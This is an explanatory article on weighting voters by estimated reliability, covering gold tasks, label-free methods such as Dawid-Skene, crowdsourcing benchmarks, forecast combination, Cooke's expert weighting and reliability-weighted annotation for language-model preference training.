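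In practice, plug-in weights can become useful much sooner. Berend and Kontorovich simulated a group of five with one nearly perfect voter, two who were right about 75% of the time and two close to 50%. The cautious weights did better at first, but the plug-in weights overtook them at about 13 tasks per voter. When the simulation drew reliabilities evenly from 0 to 100%, the plug-in weights took the lead at about 60 tasks. In that second case the Bayesian rule beat both throughout, as expected, because its prior matched how the simulation drew the reliabilities.

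### Does the group perform as well as its scores predict?

An operator who takes the raw scores in the 9-7-6 example at face value expects the first voter, and so the group, to be right 90% of the time, but the group is right only 70%. With the pseudo-counts, the estimated reliabilities are 80%, 70% and 65%, and the majority's expected accuracy is 80.7%, much closer to its true accuracy of 78.4%.

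Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, prove that expected and actual accuracy agree on average if the scores are unbiased and the voters' reliabilities vary independently. Once the scores fix which groups of voters can win, the whole group's accuracy is a sum of products in which each voter's reliability appears once, and the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. The result holds however noisy the scores are. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) has a similar theorem, that the probabilities from a Bayesian vote match how often it is right.

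A group can be as accurate as predicted and still do worse than it would with the true weights. Bai and colleagues limit that loss too. If *A* is the predicted accuracy, *sᵢ* a voter's score and *dᵢ* the furthest that the voter's true reliability can be from the score, then

$$\text{average loss}\;\le\;\frac{1-A}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_i}{1-s_i}$$

If voters score 80%, 70% and 65%, and each score is within 5 points of the voter's true accuracy, the loss is at most 5.4 points. In the paper's numerical examples, the loss was usually close to zero and hardly changed with the number of voters. But ten gold tasks can't guarantee that a score is within 5 points, or any other set distance, of the true accuracy, because even someone guessing at random gets exactly 9 right about 1% of the time.

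Bai and colleagues also find that overestimating a voter usually does more harm than underestimating one. Their evidence is a numerical example with four voters, not a theorem, but the same pattern holds for three voters who are each right 70% of the time. If two of them have accurate scores, underestimating the third does no harm as long as the score stays above 50%, while a score above 84.5% lets that voter decide every vote alone. The group with reliabilities of 90%, 60% and 60% is an exception, because overestimating the strong voter does no harm, while a score below 69% lowers the group's accuracy by 10.8 percentage points.

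### What "unbiased" requires

"Unbiased" has two meanings here, and a raw score satisfies only the first. In ordinary statistics, an estimate is unbiased if it is right on average for a given voter. Raw scores meet this standard, since a 70% voter averages 7 out of 10 over many tests. Bai and colleagues instead need the average true reliability of all voters with a given score to equal that score. Voters who score 9 out of 10 include many lucky ones, so their average reliability is normally below 90%. It is 80% if the prior behind the pseudo-counts is right.

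Choosing voters by their scores tends to overstate the skill of those chosen. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The optimizer's curse* that the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased. In their example, quoted on the page *Optimizer's curse*, the highest of three equally good options looks better than it is by 0.85 standard deviations on average. Likewise, if three voters are each right 70% of the time, the highest of their scores on ten questions averages 8.2.

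Longer tests reduce the effect but don't remove it. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate that the top scores on 14 AI benchmarks were 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points. They also split each benchmark in half, ranked the models on one half of the tasks and rescored them on the other. The top score was off by 2.38 points on average, and their correction reduced this error to 0.73 points.

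Suppose an operator admits three voters because each scored 9 out of 10, but each is really right only 70% of the time. Based on their scores, their majority should be right 97.2% of the time, but it is actually right 78.4% of the time. The inflated scores don't change the group's decisions, because all three weights are inflated equally. Decisions get worse when one of these recruits joins two 70% voters whose scores are accurate because their records are long. The recruit's plug-in weight of 2.20 exceeds their combined 1.69, so the recruit outvotes them even when they agree.

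Retesting the chosen voters on new gold tasks removes the selection effect. Pseudo-counts also remove it if they describe the whole pool of candidates, because the estimates are then right on average at every score, including the highest.

Selecting only the best judges may also be unnecessary. Li compared full panels of AI judges with panels of the five highest scorers on four sets of labelled comparisons. After Li used known answers to correct each panel's confidence, the small panels had 19% to 123% more log loss, a penalty for putting low probability on the right answer. Before that correction, dropping weak judges could improve plain accuracy. Li had at least 175 known answers for fitting each panel, so the result is weak evidence about panels with only ten known answers.

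## How can skill be estimated when nobody knows the right answers?

Gold tasks cost money, and in many settings none exist. **Label-free estimation** estimates each voter's skill without them, using only the pattern of agreement among the votes. It works because independent voters who are usually right must also usually agree. On two-option tasks, a voter who agrees with good voters only half the time is probably guessing.

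### From agreement to reliability

Suppose each task has two options, each voter has a single reliability, and voters err independently. Two voters agree when both are right or both are wrong, and disagree when exactly one is right. Their **agreement score** is the share of tasks on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. For voters *i* and *j* it should be

$$c_{ij}=\big[p_ip_j+(1-p_i)(1-p_j)\big]-\big[p_i(1-p_j)+(1-p_i)p_j\big]=(2p_i-1)(2p_j-1)$$

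The quantity 2*p* − 1 is a voter's edge over guessing, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for someone who is always right.

One score gives only the product of two edges. A score of 0.32 fits a 90% voter paired with a 70% voter, but it also fits a perfect voter paired with a 66% one, or two voters at 78.3%. A third voter adds two more scores, which makes three equations for three unknowns. Suppose voters 1 and 2 have a score of 0.32, voters 1 and 3 a score of 0.16, and voters 2 and 3 a score of 0.08, so the pairs agree on 66%, 58% and 54% of tasks. Multiplying the two scores that involve voter 1 and dividing by the third cancels the other voters' edges:

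$$(2p_1-1)^2=\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}=\frac{0.32\times0.16}{0.08}=0.64$$

Voter 1 therefore has an edge of 0.8 and a reliability of 90%. The same steps give the others edges of 0.4 and 0.2, or reliabilities of 70% and 60%. If voter 3 were guessing, both scores involving voter 3 would be zero, leaving the same problem as with two voters. This is why *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) requires at least three voters whose reliability differs from 50%.

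In practice, the scores come from a limited number of tasks, and the formula divides by the score for voters 2 and 3. Over 100 tasks, there is about a 24% chance that these two agree on half or fewer, which makes the divisor zero or negative. The formula works with many tasks, but measuring the 90% voter as precisely as gold testing does takes about 64 times as many. If the other two voters were also 90% reliable, it would take only about 1.4 times as many. Estimating skill without labels therefore takes far more tasks in a weak group than in a strong one.

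Bonald and Combes prove that no method can avoid this entirely. Any method has to measure each voter against some pair of the others, and in the worst case the number of tasks needed grows with the inverse square of that pair's agreement score. For each voter, their method picks the pair of other voters with the strongest score and applies the three-voter formula. It needs close to the theoretical minimum number of tasks, and it can update after every task because it needs only running totals for each pair.

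*Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2014) uses the same three-voter formula and adds a margin of error. It puts a range around each of the three agreement rates and calculates the highest and lowest error rates those ranges allow. In one test, 19 crowd workers judged whether the two photos in each of 48 pairs showed the same athlete. The calculated error ranges contained the workers' measured error rates at least as often as the stated confidence level required. On a set of student grades, they did so slightly less often than required, but only at confidence levels below 70%. The workers' errors in these tests were not independent, since everyone did worse on the hard tasks, so the method can tolerate some violation of its assumptions.

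### Mostly right or mostly wrong?

Voters with reliabilities of 10%, 30% and 40% have edges of −0.8, −0.4 and −0.2. The pairwise products of these edges are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08, the same as for voters with reliabilities of 90%, 70% and 60%. When the two answers are equally common, a mostly right group and its mostly wrong mirror image produce the same pattern of votes, so more data cannot separate them.

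The usual solution is to assume that the voters' average reliability is above 50%. Bonald and Combes make this assumption, as does *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011). Individual voters can still be worse than chance. In a large, competent group, a player who has mixed up the jump and duck keys will have negative agreement scores with the others, so the system can detect the mix-up.

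In a small group, one player who is usually wrong can break the assumption that average reliability is above 50%. Reliabilities of 10%, 70% and 60% average 46.7%, so the method would estimate the mirror image, 90%, 30% and 40%. The weighted vote would then always match the first player's vote and be right only 10% of the time.

With more than two options, the mirror image disappears because there are several ways to be wrong. Rozza and colleagues prove that if errors spread evenly over the wrong options and at least three voters do better or worse than chance, the voting pattern determines every voter's reliability, even when all the voters do worse than random guessing.

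### The Dawid-Skene method

The best-known label-free method is older than crowd work and came from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often observers make mistakes in patient records when the true value is unavailable. In the **Dawid-Skene model**, each task has a hidden true answer, each voter has fixed error rates, and voters err independently once the true answer is given. The algorithm alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the voters:

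1. Take the majority answer to each task as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each voter's error rates by comparing the voter's answers with the current guesses.
3. Use those error rates to work out how probable each possible answer is for each task.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

With two equally likely options, *A* and *B*, and one reliability per voter, steps 2 and 3 are

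$$p_i\leftarrow\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}P_t(\text{voter }i\text{'s answer}),\qquad \frac{P_t(A)}{P_t(B)}\leftarrow\prod_{i\text{ chose }A}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\prod_{i\text{ chose }B}\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

where *m* is the number of tasks and *Pₜ* is the current probability of an answer to task *t*. The second formula is the log-odds vote from before, except that it keeps the odds instead of declaring a winner. An answer that is 60% likely to be right then counts as 0.6 of a correct answer in the next round.

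If the voters from the earlier example, with reliabilities of 90%, 70% and 60%, vote on enough tasks for the effect of chance to be negligible, all three will agree on 39% of them. Voter 1 will disagree with the other two on 15% of tasks, voter 2 on 19% and voter 3 on 27%.

| Round | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Chance that voter 1 is right when standing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 81.0% | 73.0% | 33% |
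| 2 | 82.5% | 76.9% | 66.1% | 42% |
| 4 | 82.1% | 74.9% | 62.2% | 48% |
| 6 | 82.5% | 74.4% | 61.3% | 51% |
| True values | 90% | 70% | 60% | 72% |

The first round's skill estimates are too high for the weaker voters, because each voter helps form the majority that serves as the answer key. Later rounds correct this. In the sixth, voter 1's vote begins to outweigh the other two combined, which raises the group's accuracy from 83.4% to 90%. The estimates then approach the true values over many more rounds, and Dawid and Skene described the procedure as "slow but sure".

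"Sure" means that no round makes the estimates fit the votes worse. The procedure can still stop at a local optimum, where every small change worsens the fit even though a better solution exists. It also gets stuck if it estimates a voter's skill at exactly 100%. That voter gets infinite weight, so the estimated answers match the voter's own and the estimate stays at 100% in every later round. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2016) avoids this by keeping all estimates a small distance away from 0 and 100%.

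A solution that fits the votes better can still be less accurate. Rozza and colleagues gave the algorithm one answer per question from each of nine language models. When they started it with every model's reliability estimated at 60%, its solution was right on more than 70% of test questions. When they started it at 30%, the solution fitted the votes better but was right on about 9%.

### One number or a full table

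Dawid and Skene's original model gives each voter a full table of error rates, with an entry for how often the voter answers *h* when the truth is *g*. The table can show that a voter never misses a cat but often mistakes foxes for dogs. Because each row adds up to 100%, a table for *K* options has *K*(*K* − 1) free numbers, which is two for a yes-or-no question (the sensitivity and specificity from before) and 20 for a five-point scale.

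Full tables need far more data than a single reliability per voter. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (Li and Yu, 2014) describes a web-search dataset in which 177 workers gave 15,539 ratings on a five-point scale. That is about 88 ratings per worker, or between four and five for each number in the table. The row for a rare answer may be based on one or two tasks, whose true answers are also uncertain. Li and Yu warn that full tables often overfit small datasets, meaning that they record chance patterns as if they were real habits. A single reliability captures less detail, but its estimate is more stable. A compromise is to estimate one accuracy for each true answer and spread the errors evenly over the other answers. Pseudo-counts help here for the same reason as with gold tasks.

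### Later methods

*Message passing.* Karger and colleagues designed an algorithm for crowds where each worker does one small batch of tasks and may never return. It treats answers as +1 or −1 and passes numbers between tasks and workers. The number a task sends to a worker is the sum of the other workers' answers, each multiplied by that worker's current score. The number a worker sends to a task measures how well the worker's answers to the other tasks match the current estimates for those tasks. Leaving out the recipient prevents workers from confirming their own answers, which was the flaw in the first round above.

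Karger and colleagues prove that, to bring the error down to *ε*, each task needs a number of votes proportional to

$$\frac1q\ln\frac1\varepsilon,\qquad q=\text{the average of }(2p-1)^2\text{ over the crowd}$$

If one worker in ten is always right and the rest guess, *q* is 0.1, the same as for a crowd in which everyone is right 65.8% of the time. No other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even if it uses earlier answers to choose each new question. This limit applies only when good workers cannot be found again, so a system that can recognise and reuse them may do much better.

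*Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) replaces the majority vote in step 1 with a more careful first guess. According to *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* (Gao, Lu and Zhou, 2016), the method splits the voters at random into three groups and measures how the groups' answers vary together, in pairs and all three at once. It uses these measurements to solve for each group's average error table, and then for each voter's own. This is the three-voter calculation with groups in place of single voters and tables in place of single numbers.

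Gao and colleagues prove that, with enough tasks, one further update from this start gives the best possible error rate. The number of tasks their proof requires grows with the inverse 13th power of a measure of how well the groups tell the options apart, so halving that measure multiplies the required tasks by about 8,000. Far fewer tasks may be enough, because the proof shows only that this many is sufficient.

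*Iterative weighted majority voting*, Li and Yu's method, is simpler and faster. It takes a vote and scores each voter by the share of their answers that match the result. It then multiplies that share by the number of answer options, subtracts 1 to get the voter's weight, and takes a new vote with those weights. With two options, this weight is twice the cautious one that Berend and Kontorovich proposed for short records.

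The method treats each winning answer as certain, so it can get stuck where Dawid-Skene does not. In the example above, the first vote gives weights of 0.70, 0.62 and 0.46. Voters 2 and 3 together still outweigh voter 1, so no answer changes and the group's accuracy stays at 83.4%.

Li and Yu prove an error bound for a version that reweights only once. With two options, *M* voters who all answer *N* tasks, and average reliability far enough above one half, the expected share of wrong answers is at most

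$$\exp\left[-\frac{8MN^2 s^4(1-\eta)^2}{M^2N+(M+N)^2}\right],\qquad s^2=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(p_i-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

where *η* is a correction that shrinks quickly as the group grows. For 31 voters, "far enough" means an average above 63.6%. The bound is loose. For 31 voters who are each right 80% of the time on 1,000 tasks, it allows an error of 39%, while a plain equal vote would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. Its shape is more informative, because with a fixed number of tasks the bound improves only until there are about √*N* voters and then gets worse. Each new voter brings another weight to estimate, and the record for estimating it is no longer than before.

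### Compared with an equal vote

If the estimates are accurate enough, a weighted vote does almost as well as it would with the true reliabilities. Gao and colleagues show that in large groups the error of the best rule shrinks at the same rate as *R*, the product of 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)) over all voters from the limits above. A vote with sufficiently accurate estimated weights matches that rate. The error of an equal vote shrinks more slowly unless all voters are equally skilled. Their formulas imply that in a large group where half the voters are right 90% of the time and half are right 60% of the time, an equal vote needs about 1.6 times as many voters to reach the same very low error.

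The gap is widest when most voters are guessing. Gao and Zhou consider a crowd of *n* voters in which about *n*^δ are always right and all the others toss a coin, where δ is between 0 and 1. The coin-tossers mostly cancel out, but by chance they still lean one way by about √*n* votes. An equal vote therefore becomes reliable only if the experts outnumber √*n*:

- If δ is above ½, the error of the equal vote falls to zero as the crowd grows.
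- If δ is exactly ½, the error settles at about 16%. An example is 100 experts among 10,000 voters.
- If δ is below ½, the error approaches 50%, so the vote becomes a coin toss itself.

The error of the Dawid-Skene method is at most exp(−*C n*^δ) for some constant *C*, so it falls exponentially in the number of experts in all three cases. The method can identify the experts because they always agree with one another. But finding them takes data, and Gao and Zhou's proof assumes that the number of tasks exceeds *n*² times its own logarithm, which is about two billion tasks for 10,000 voters.

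Gao and Zhou's second comparison favours the equal vote. Half the voters are right 80% of the time on common tasks and guess on rare ones, while the other half do the reverse. The model is wrong because it assigns each voter one reliability when each has two. Because most tasks are common, the algorithm gives nearly all the weight to the first half, so voters who are guessing decide the rare tasks.

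With 100 voters and 10,000 tasks, of which 100 are rare, Dawid-Skene would get about half of the rare tasks wrong. An equal vote would get fewer than one in a thousand wrong for both common and rare tasks, because half the voters are competent at each kind of task and the others' guesses mostly cancel out. The learned weights cause errors on only about 0.5% of all tasks, but nearly all of those errors are on rare tasks. In the dinosaur game, the voters could clear every low obstacle but hit half of the high ones.

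Li and Yu found that Dawid-Skene did worse than an equal vote when 17 workers judged whether smiles in 159 photographs were genuine. Their explanation, which looks right, is that different workers were good at different images.

### Agreement without correctness

All these methods measure how often voters agree, then estimate how often each voter is correct by assuming that voters err independently. If that assumption fails, the estimates can be badly wrong even with unlimited data.

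The voters in the earlier example are right 90% of the time on easy tasks, 10% on misleading ones and 70% overall. Two of them agree as often on misleading tasks, where both are probably wrong, as on easy tasks, where both are probably right. Their agreement score is 0.64 on both kinds, so the three-voter formula estimates each voter's edge at 0.8 and reliability at 90%. Those estimates imply that a majority of three will be right 97.2% of the time, but the true figure is 73.6%.

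A better algorithm would not help, because if the two answers are equally common, these voters produce exactly the same pattern of votes as three independent voters who really are right 90% of the time. The formula measures how closely each voter follows whatever they all respond to, which may be the truth or a misleading signal. Copies of one voter are an extreme case, since they agree perfectly however often they are wrong.

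Karger and colleagues mention one way around the problem, which is to define the right answer as whatever most of the crowd would say. The estimates then describe how well each voter predicts the crowd, which may be all a client wants when asking whether a picture is suitable for children. This definition doesn't help a group steering a dinosaur, because the obstacle's position doesn't depend on what the players agree on.

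A modest number of gold tasks can expose the error, even if there are too few to set the weights. A voter who is 90% reliable should get about 45 of 50 such tasks right, but these voters, whose estimated reliability is 90%, would get about 35.

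## Has weighting beaten equal votes in human crowds and expert panels?

Weighted votes have usually beaten equal votes in human crowds, but in the broadest comparisons the best-known weighting methods gain only one to three percentage points on average. On single datasets the gain ranges from zero to about ten points, and some weighted votes do worse than equal ones. When experts estimate a number instead of choosing an option, a plain average is even harder to beat.

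### Seventeen methods on five crowd datasets

*Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested 17 methods on five collections of answers from crowd workers. In the main test, the methods' only input was the workers' answers, and the correct answers were used only for scoring. The table gives the accuracy of three of the methods. ZenCrowd (ZC) estimates a single reliability for each worker, while Dawid-Skene estimates a full table of each worker's errors.

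| Task | Options | Answers per task | Uniform majority | ZC | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product matching | 2 | 3 | 89.66% | 92.80% | 93.66% |
| Tweet sentiment | 2 | 20 | 93.31% | 95.10% | 96.00% |
| Document relevance | 4 | 4.9 | 54.19% | 48.21% | 61.30% |
| Adult-content rating | 4 | 8.4 | 36.04% | 35.34% | 36.05% |

The gain on product matching is larger than it looks. Workers had to say whether two descriptions referred to the same product, and in about 88% of pairs they did not, so answering "different" every time would be about 88% accurate. The F1 score is a better measure here. It combines the share of true matches that a method finds with the share of its claimed matches that are right. The uniform majority scored 59.1% on F1, ZC 63.6% and Dawid-Skene 71.6%. Zheng and colleagues explain that one visible difference shows that two products differ, but confirming a match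 requires checking every feature. Workers were therefore good at identifying different products but poor at identifying matches, which favours the full tables.

On document relevance, where the average worker was right only 53% of the time, ZC scored six points lower than the equal vote. This was partly because of its starting estimates of each worker's accuracy. With better ones, ZC reached 55.2%.

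The adult-content figures are doubtful. Ustalov, Pavlichenko and Tseitlin (2021), in *Learning from Crowds with Crowd-Kit*, ran their own versions of the methods on the same four datasets. Their uniform-majority and Dawid-Skene results were within about a percentage point of the earlier ones on the first three datasets, but on adult content they got 76.3% for the uniform majority and 74.8% for Dawid-Skene. Zheng and colleagues reported that the average worker was 65% accurate, so a vote that scores 36% suggests a fault in the data or the marking. Neither set of adult-content figures shows a real gain from weighting.

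In the fifth task, ten workers scored the strength of an emotion in each text on a scale from −100 to 100. The plain mean missed the true score by 12.02 points on average, and the three weighted methods missed it by 12.20, 13.91 and 16.36.

### When the gain is large

The theory predicts that weighting should help most when voters differ widely in skill and each task has few answers. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) provides figures to check this on six datasets. The table sorts the datasets by the standard deviation of the workers' accuracies. The last two columns give the change in F1 score, in points, compared with an equal-vote majority. "One weight" is Wawa, a method that weights workers by how often they agree with the consensus.

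| Task | Answers per item | Spread of accuracy | One weight | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music genres | 4.2 | 24.4 points | +10.2 | +7.8 |
| Film-review sentiment | 5.6 | 17.2 points | +0.5 | +2.6 |
| Look-alike animals | 5.0 | 14.6 points | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 10 | 12.4 points | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| Small photographs, few labels | 3 | 6.2 points | 0.0 | −0.4 |
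| Small photographs, many labels | 51 | 5.7 points | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The gains from weighting shrink almost in step with the spread in workers' measured accuracy. Part of that spread is luck, since workers on the sentence task gave only 34 answers each on average, and with so few answers even equally skilled workers would differ by about six points. With 51 labels per photograph, an equal vote was already right 99.2% of the time, so there was almost nothing left to correct. With three labels there were more errors, but the workers were too similar in skill for weights to help.

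The single weight did better on the music task because the average worker had labelled only 67 clips, too few to estimate the 90 free parameters in a full error table for ten genres. The animal task has 15 classes, so its table has 210 free parameters, but each worker had labelled about 2,600 pictures. That was enough to estimate which species each worker mixed up, and the table gained more than twice as much as the single weight.

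### What gold tasks add

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether gold tasks improve these methods. For the tweets, every worker answered 20 gold tasks before starting, and the algorithms used the scores to improve their initial estimates of each worker's skill. No method's accuracy changed by more than 0.1 points. For the other datasets, they simulated this test by randomly drawing 20 of each worker's answers and treating them as graded gold-task answers. ZC's accuracy rose seven points on document relevance, but most other changes were below one and a half points, and some were losses. The simulation may overstate the benefit of gold tasks, because the drawn answers came from the same tasks later used to score the methods.

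In a second test, they hid gold tasks, which have known answers, among the ordinary ones. They gave the methods the right answers to up to half of all tasks and scored them on the rest. Accuracy generally rose with the share of answers revealed, but it barely changed on the tweets, where the methods could already identify the weak workers from the 20 answers to each tweet.

These tests add gold tasks to label-free estimation. *SQUARE* (Sheshadri and Lease, 2013) also tested gold tasks alone. Averaged over seven two-option datasets, an equal-vote majority was right on 79.2% of tasks. Error tables fitted only to gold tasks raised this to between 80.3% and 80.7%, whether the gold tasks made up a tenth of the dataset or nine tenths. Dawid-Skene without gold tasks reached 82.2%, presumably because it could learn from every answer a worker gave.

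### Two wider benchmarks

SQUARE confirms that the choice of weighting method matters as much as the decision to weight. Without gold tasks, ZC averaged 77.2%, two points below the equal vote, and it clearly beat the equal vote only when given gold answers to most of the tasks. Weighting did not help on a dataset about the order of events, where the equal vote was already 93.9% accurate, or on one with only 100 tasks, which provided little data for estimating skill. GLAD, which also estimates how hard each picture is, did best on the smile photographs where Li and Yu had found Dawid-Skene worse than an equal vote.

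Sheshadri and Lease then replaced the workers' answers with simulated ones. When the simulated workers were right 65% of the time on average, the uniform majority scored 67.2% and Dawid-Skene 85.3%. This 18-point gap is six times the gap on the real answers, and they warn that it may be an artefact. A likely reason is that the simulation drew every answer independently, as Dawid-Skene assumes. Real workers make mistakes on the same hard tasks, so gains in simulations are a poor guide to gains in practice.

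*Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) compared a uniform majority with nine existing weighted methods across 19 datasets, most with about five or more answers per item. The uniform majority was right 82.0% of the time, and seven of the weighted methods averaged between 82.9% and 83.5%. The paper is often cited in favour of equal votes, though, and states that a uniform majority outperforms most models when workers are good and each item has five or more answers.

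However, the advantage was not consistent. Li and colleagues tested whether each method's wins over the uniform majority outweighed its losses across the datasets, and only GLAD passed at the 5% significance level. Several of the 19 datasets share items, so they provide less evidence than 19 independent datasets would. The results support a small average gain, but a user cannot count on it for a new dataset.

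Their own method also passed, at a stricter level. It applies the kind of shrinkage that short records need, adding 15 or 30 imaginary answers to every worker's record, and it keeps every weight at 1 or above. Average accuracy rose steeply as the number of imaginary answers grew to about ten, then changed little.

A cautious weighting rule can also hide the differences in skill it was meant to measure. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a system in which people accept or reject category labels for products. A person's weight rises when they agree with the consensus and falls when they disagree, but it can't exceed a fixed ceiling. The weight of anyone who agrees more than half the time tends to rise to that ceiling, so someone who agrees 60% of the time ends up with nearly the same weight as someone who agrees 95% of the time.

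### The forecast combination puzzle

The plain mean's win on the emotion task fits a pattern economists have known for decades. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, showed how to choose weights that minimize the error of a combined forecast. But when researchers estimate those weights from past errors, a simple average often does as well or better on new data. Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, named this the **forecast combination puzzle**.

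Suppose two forecasters make independent errors that average zero, with variances of 1 and 1.5. If the first gets weight *w* and the second 1 − *w*, the combined forecast has variance

$$V(w)=w^2+1.5\,(1-w)^2=0.6+2.5\,(w-0.6)^2$$

The best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give a variance of 0.6. Equal weights give 0.625, only 4% more, although one forecaster's error variance is 50% larger than the other's. An estimated weight therefore has to be within about 0.1 of the ideal, on average, to match the plain mean. Estimating it that accurately for these two forecasters takes about 25 past forecasts from each, or six years of quarterly figures.

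Small errors in the weights may not change the result of a vote, but any error can shift a weighted average. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) argues that errors in estimating the weights explain why simple averages often beat weighted ones. The problem grows quickly with panel size if the forecasters' errors are correlated, because the best weights for 20 forecasters then depend on 210 variances and covariances.

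Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The Forecast Combination Puzzle*, add that estimated weights are random and can bias a combined forecast even when every individual forecast is unbiased.

Forecasters' relative skill also changes. *Combining Expert Forecasts* (Genre, Kenny and colleagues, 2013) tested many schemes for combining forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Few beat the simple average for growth and unemployment. The results for inflation were better, but the gains were too unstable over time to be confident they would last.

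The simple average is still the standard benchmark in more recent work, and *Forecast Combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2023), a review of more than 50 years of research, discusses the puzzle at length. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) attributes it partly to how weighted and simple averages are compared. It shows that the usual procedure of fitting the forecasting models first and the weights afterwards can leave standard tests with little power to detect a real improvement. Estimating both together avoids this problem where feasible. A failure to beat the simple average is therefore weaker evidence against weighting than it seems, though it still gives forecasters no reason to prefer the weights.

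### Cooke's method for expert panels

Expert panels often face questions with no long record of past forecasts, such as how likely a dam is to fail. Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), instead scores each expert on a set of calibration questions, often around ten, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. These are gold tasks, but the expert gives a range instead of a single answer, usually the values they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

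Two scores determine the weight. The first, statistical accuracy, measures how well the ranges match reality. Over many questions the truth should fall below the lowest value 5% of the time, in each of the two middle intervals 45% of the time, and above the highest value 5% of the time. If *sⱼ* is the share of the *n* true values that fell in interval *j*, and *pⱼ* is the expected share, the score is

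$$C=P\!\left(\chi^2_3\;\ge\;2n\sum_{j=1}^{4}s_j\ln\frac{s_j}{p_j}\right)$$

The first score, statistical accuracy, is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly. The second score, information, is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off.

The first score can differ widely between experts with similar results. On ten questions, an expert with one true value below the range, one above it and four in each middle interval scores about 0.83. An expert with two below, two above and three in each middle interval scores about 0.10. If their ranges are equally narrow, a difference of two answers gives the first expert about eight times the weight of the second, which raises the same worry as any short track record.

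In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies. Performance weights did better in 32 of them when the same calibration questions were used to set the weights and score the results. This is a weak test because the weights were fitted to the same answers used to score them.

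Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method*, left out one calibration question at a time, set the weights from the others and predicted the missing one. Performance weights beat equal weights in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke objected that this procedure is biased against performance weights, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's score, and so their weight, in predicting that same question. The objection is sound, particularly when there are only ten questions, but it does not by itself show that the weights work.

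Colson and Cooke instead set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, averaging over every such split. Performance weights then scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. The advantage came from narrower ranges. On the test questions, the performance-weighted panel had about 75% of the equal-weight panel's statistical accuracy but about twice its information, and the overall score is the product of the two. A user who cares more about avoiding overconfidence than about narrow ranges could reasonably prefer equal weights. All of these tests use calibration questions, so they rely on the experts' skill carrying over to the questions the panel was convened to answer.

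### Annotators who train AI models

Developers of language models pay people to compare pairs of answers, then train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Several annotators may judge the same pair, and developers usually count their votes equally. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) tested a weighted alternative in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*.

Huang and colleagues applied a Dawid-Skene model to annotators' votes for answer A, answer B or a tie, and took the most probable verdict for each pair. During training, they also gave more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. They used the MultiPref dataset, which has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, and HelpSteer2, which has 11,824. On each dataset they trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with three methods, which makes twelve tests against equal voting.

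In the paper's highlighted example, Llama-3-8B trained on MultiPref with weighted votes won 46.6% of contests against an older GPT-4 model on the Arena-Hard benchmark, up from 43.7% with equal votes. Across all twelve comparisons, the Arena-Hard win rate rose in ten and fell in two, with a median change of about two points. Four of the rises were statistically significant. The two largest rises, of 20.0 and 8.2 points, came where training on equal votes had made the model much worse, and the weighted version still did worse than the model had before this training.

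The two-point gain may owe more to discarding doubtful pairs than to weighting people. Training ignores ties, which made up 12% of the MultiPref comparisons under equal votes and 29% under the Dawid-Skene model, so the weighted version learned from about 7,400 pairs instead of 9,200. As a check, Huang and colleagues kept equal votes but dropped the pairs about which the annotators felt least sure, which raised Llama's win rate from 43.7% to 45.2%. The Dawid-Skene verdicts without the extra training weights gave 45.4%. The gap was wider on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2 with a correction for answer length, where the Dawid-Skene verdicts gave 37.5% against 36.1%. An experiment that discarded the same number of pairs under both rules would separate the two effects.

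The HelpSteer2 results are harder to interpret because the dataset does not identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues treated everyone listed in the same position as one person, so a "reliability score" may reflect many people's work.

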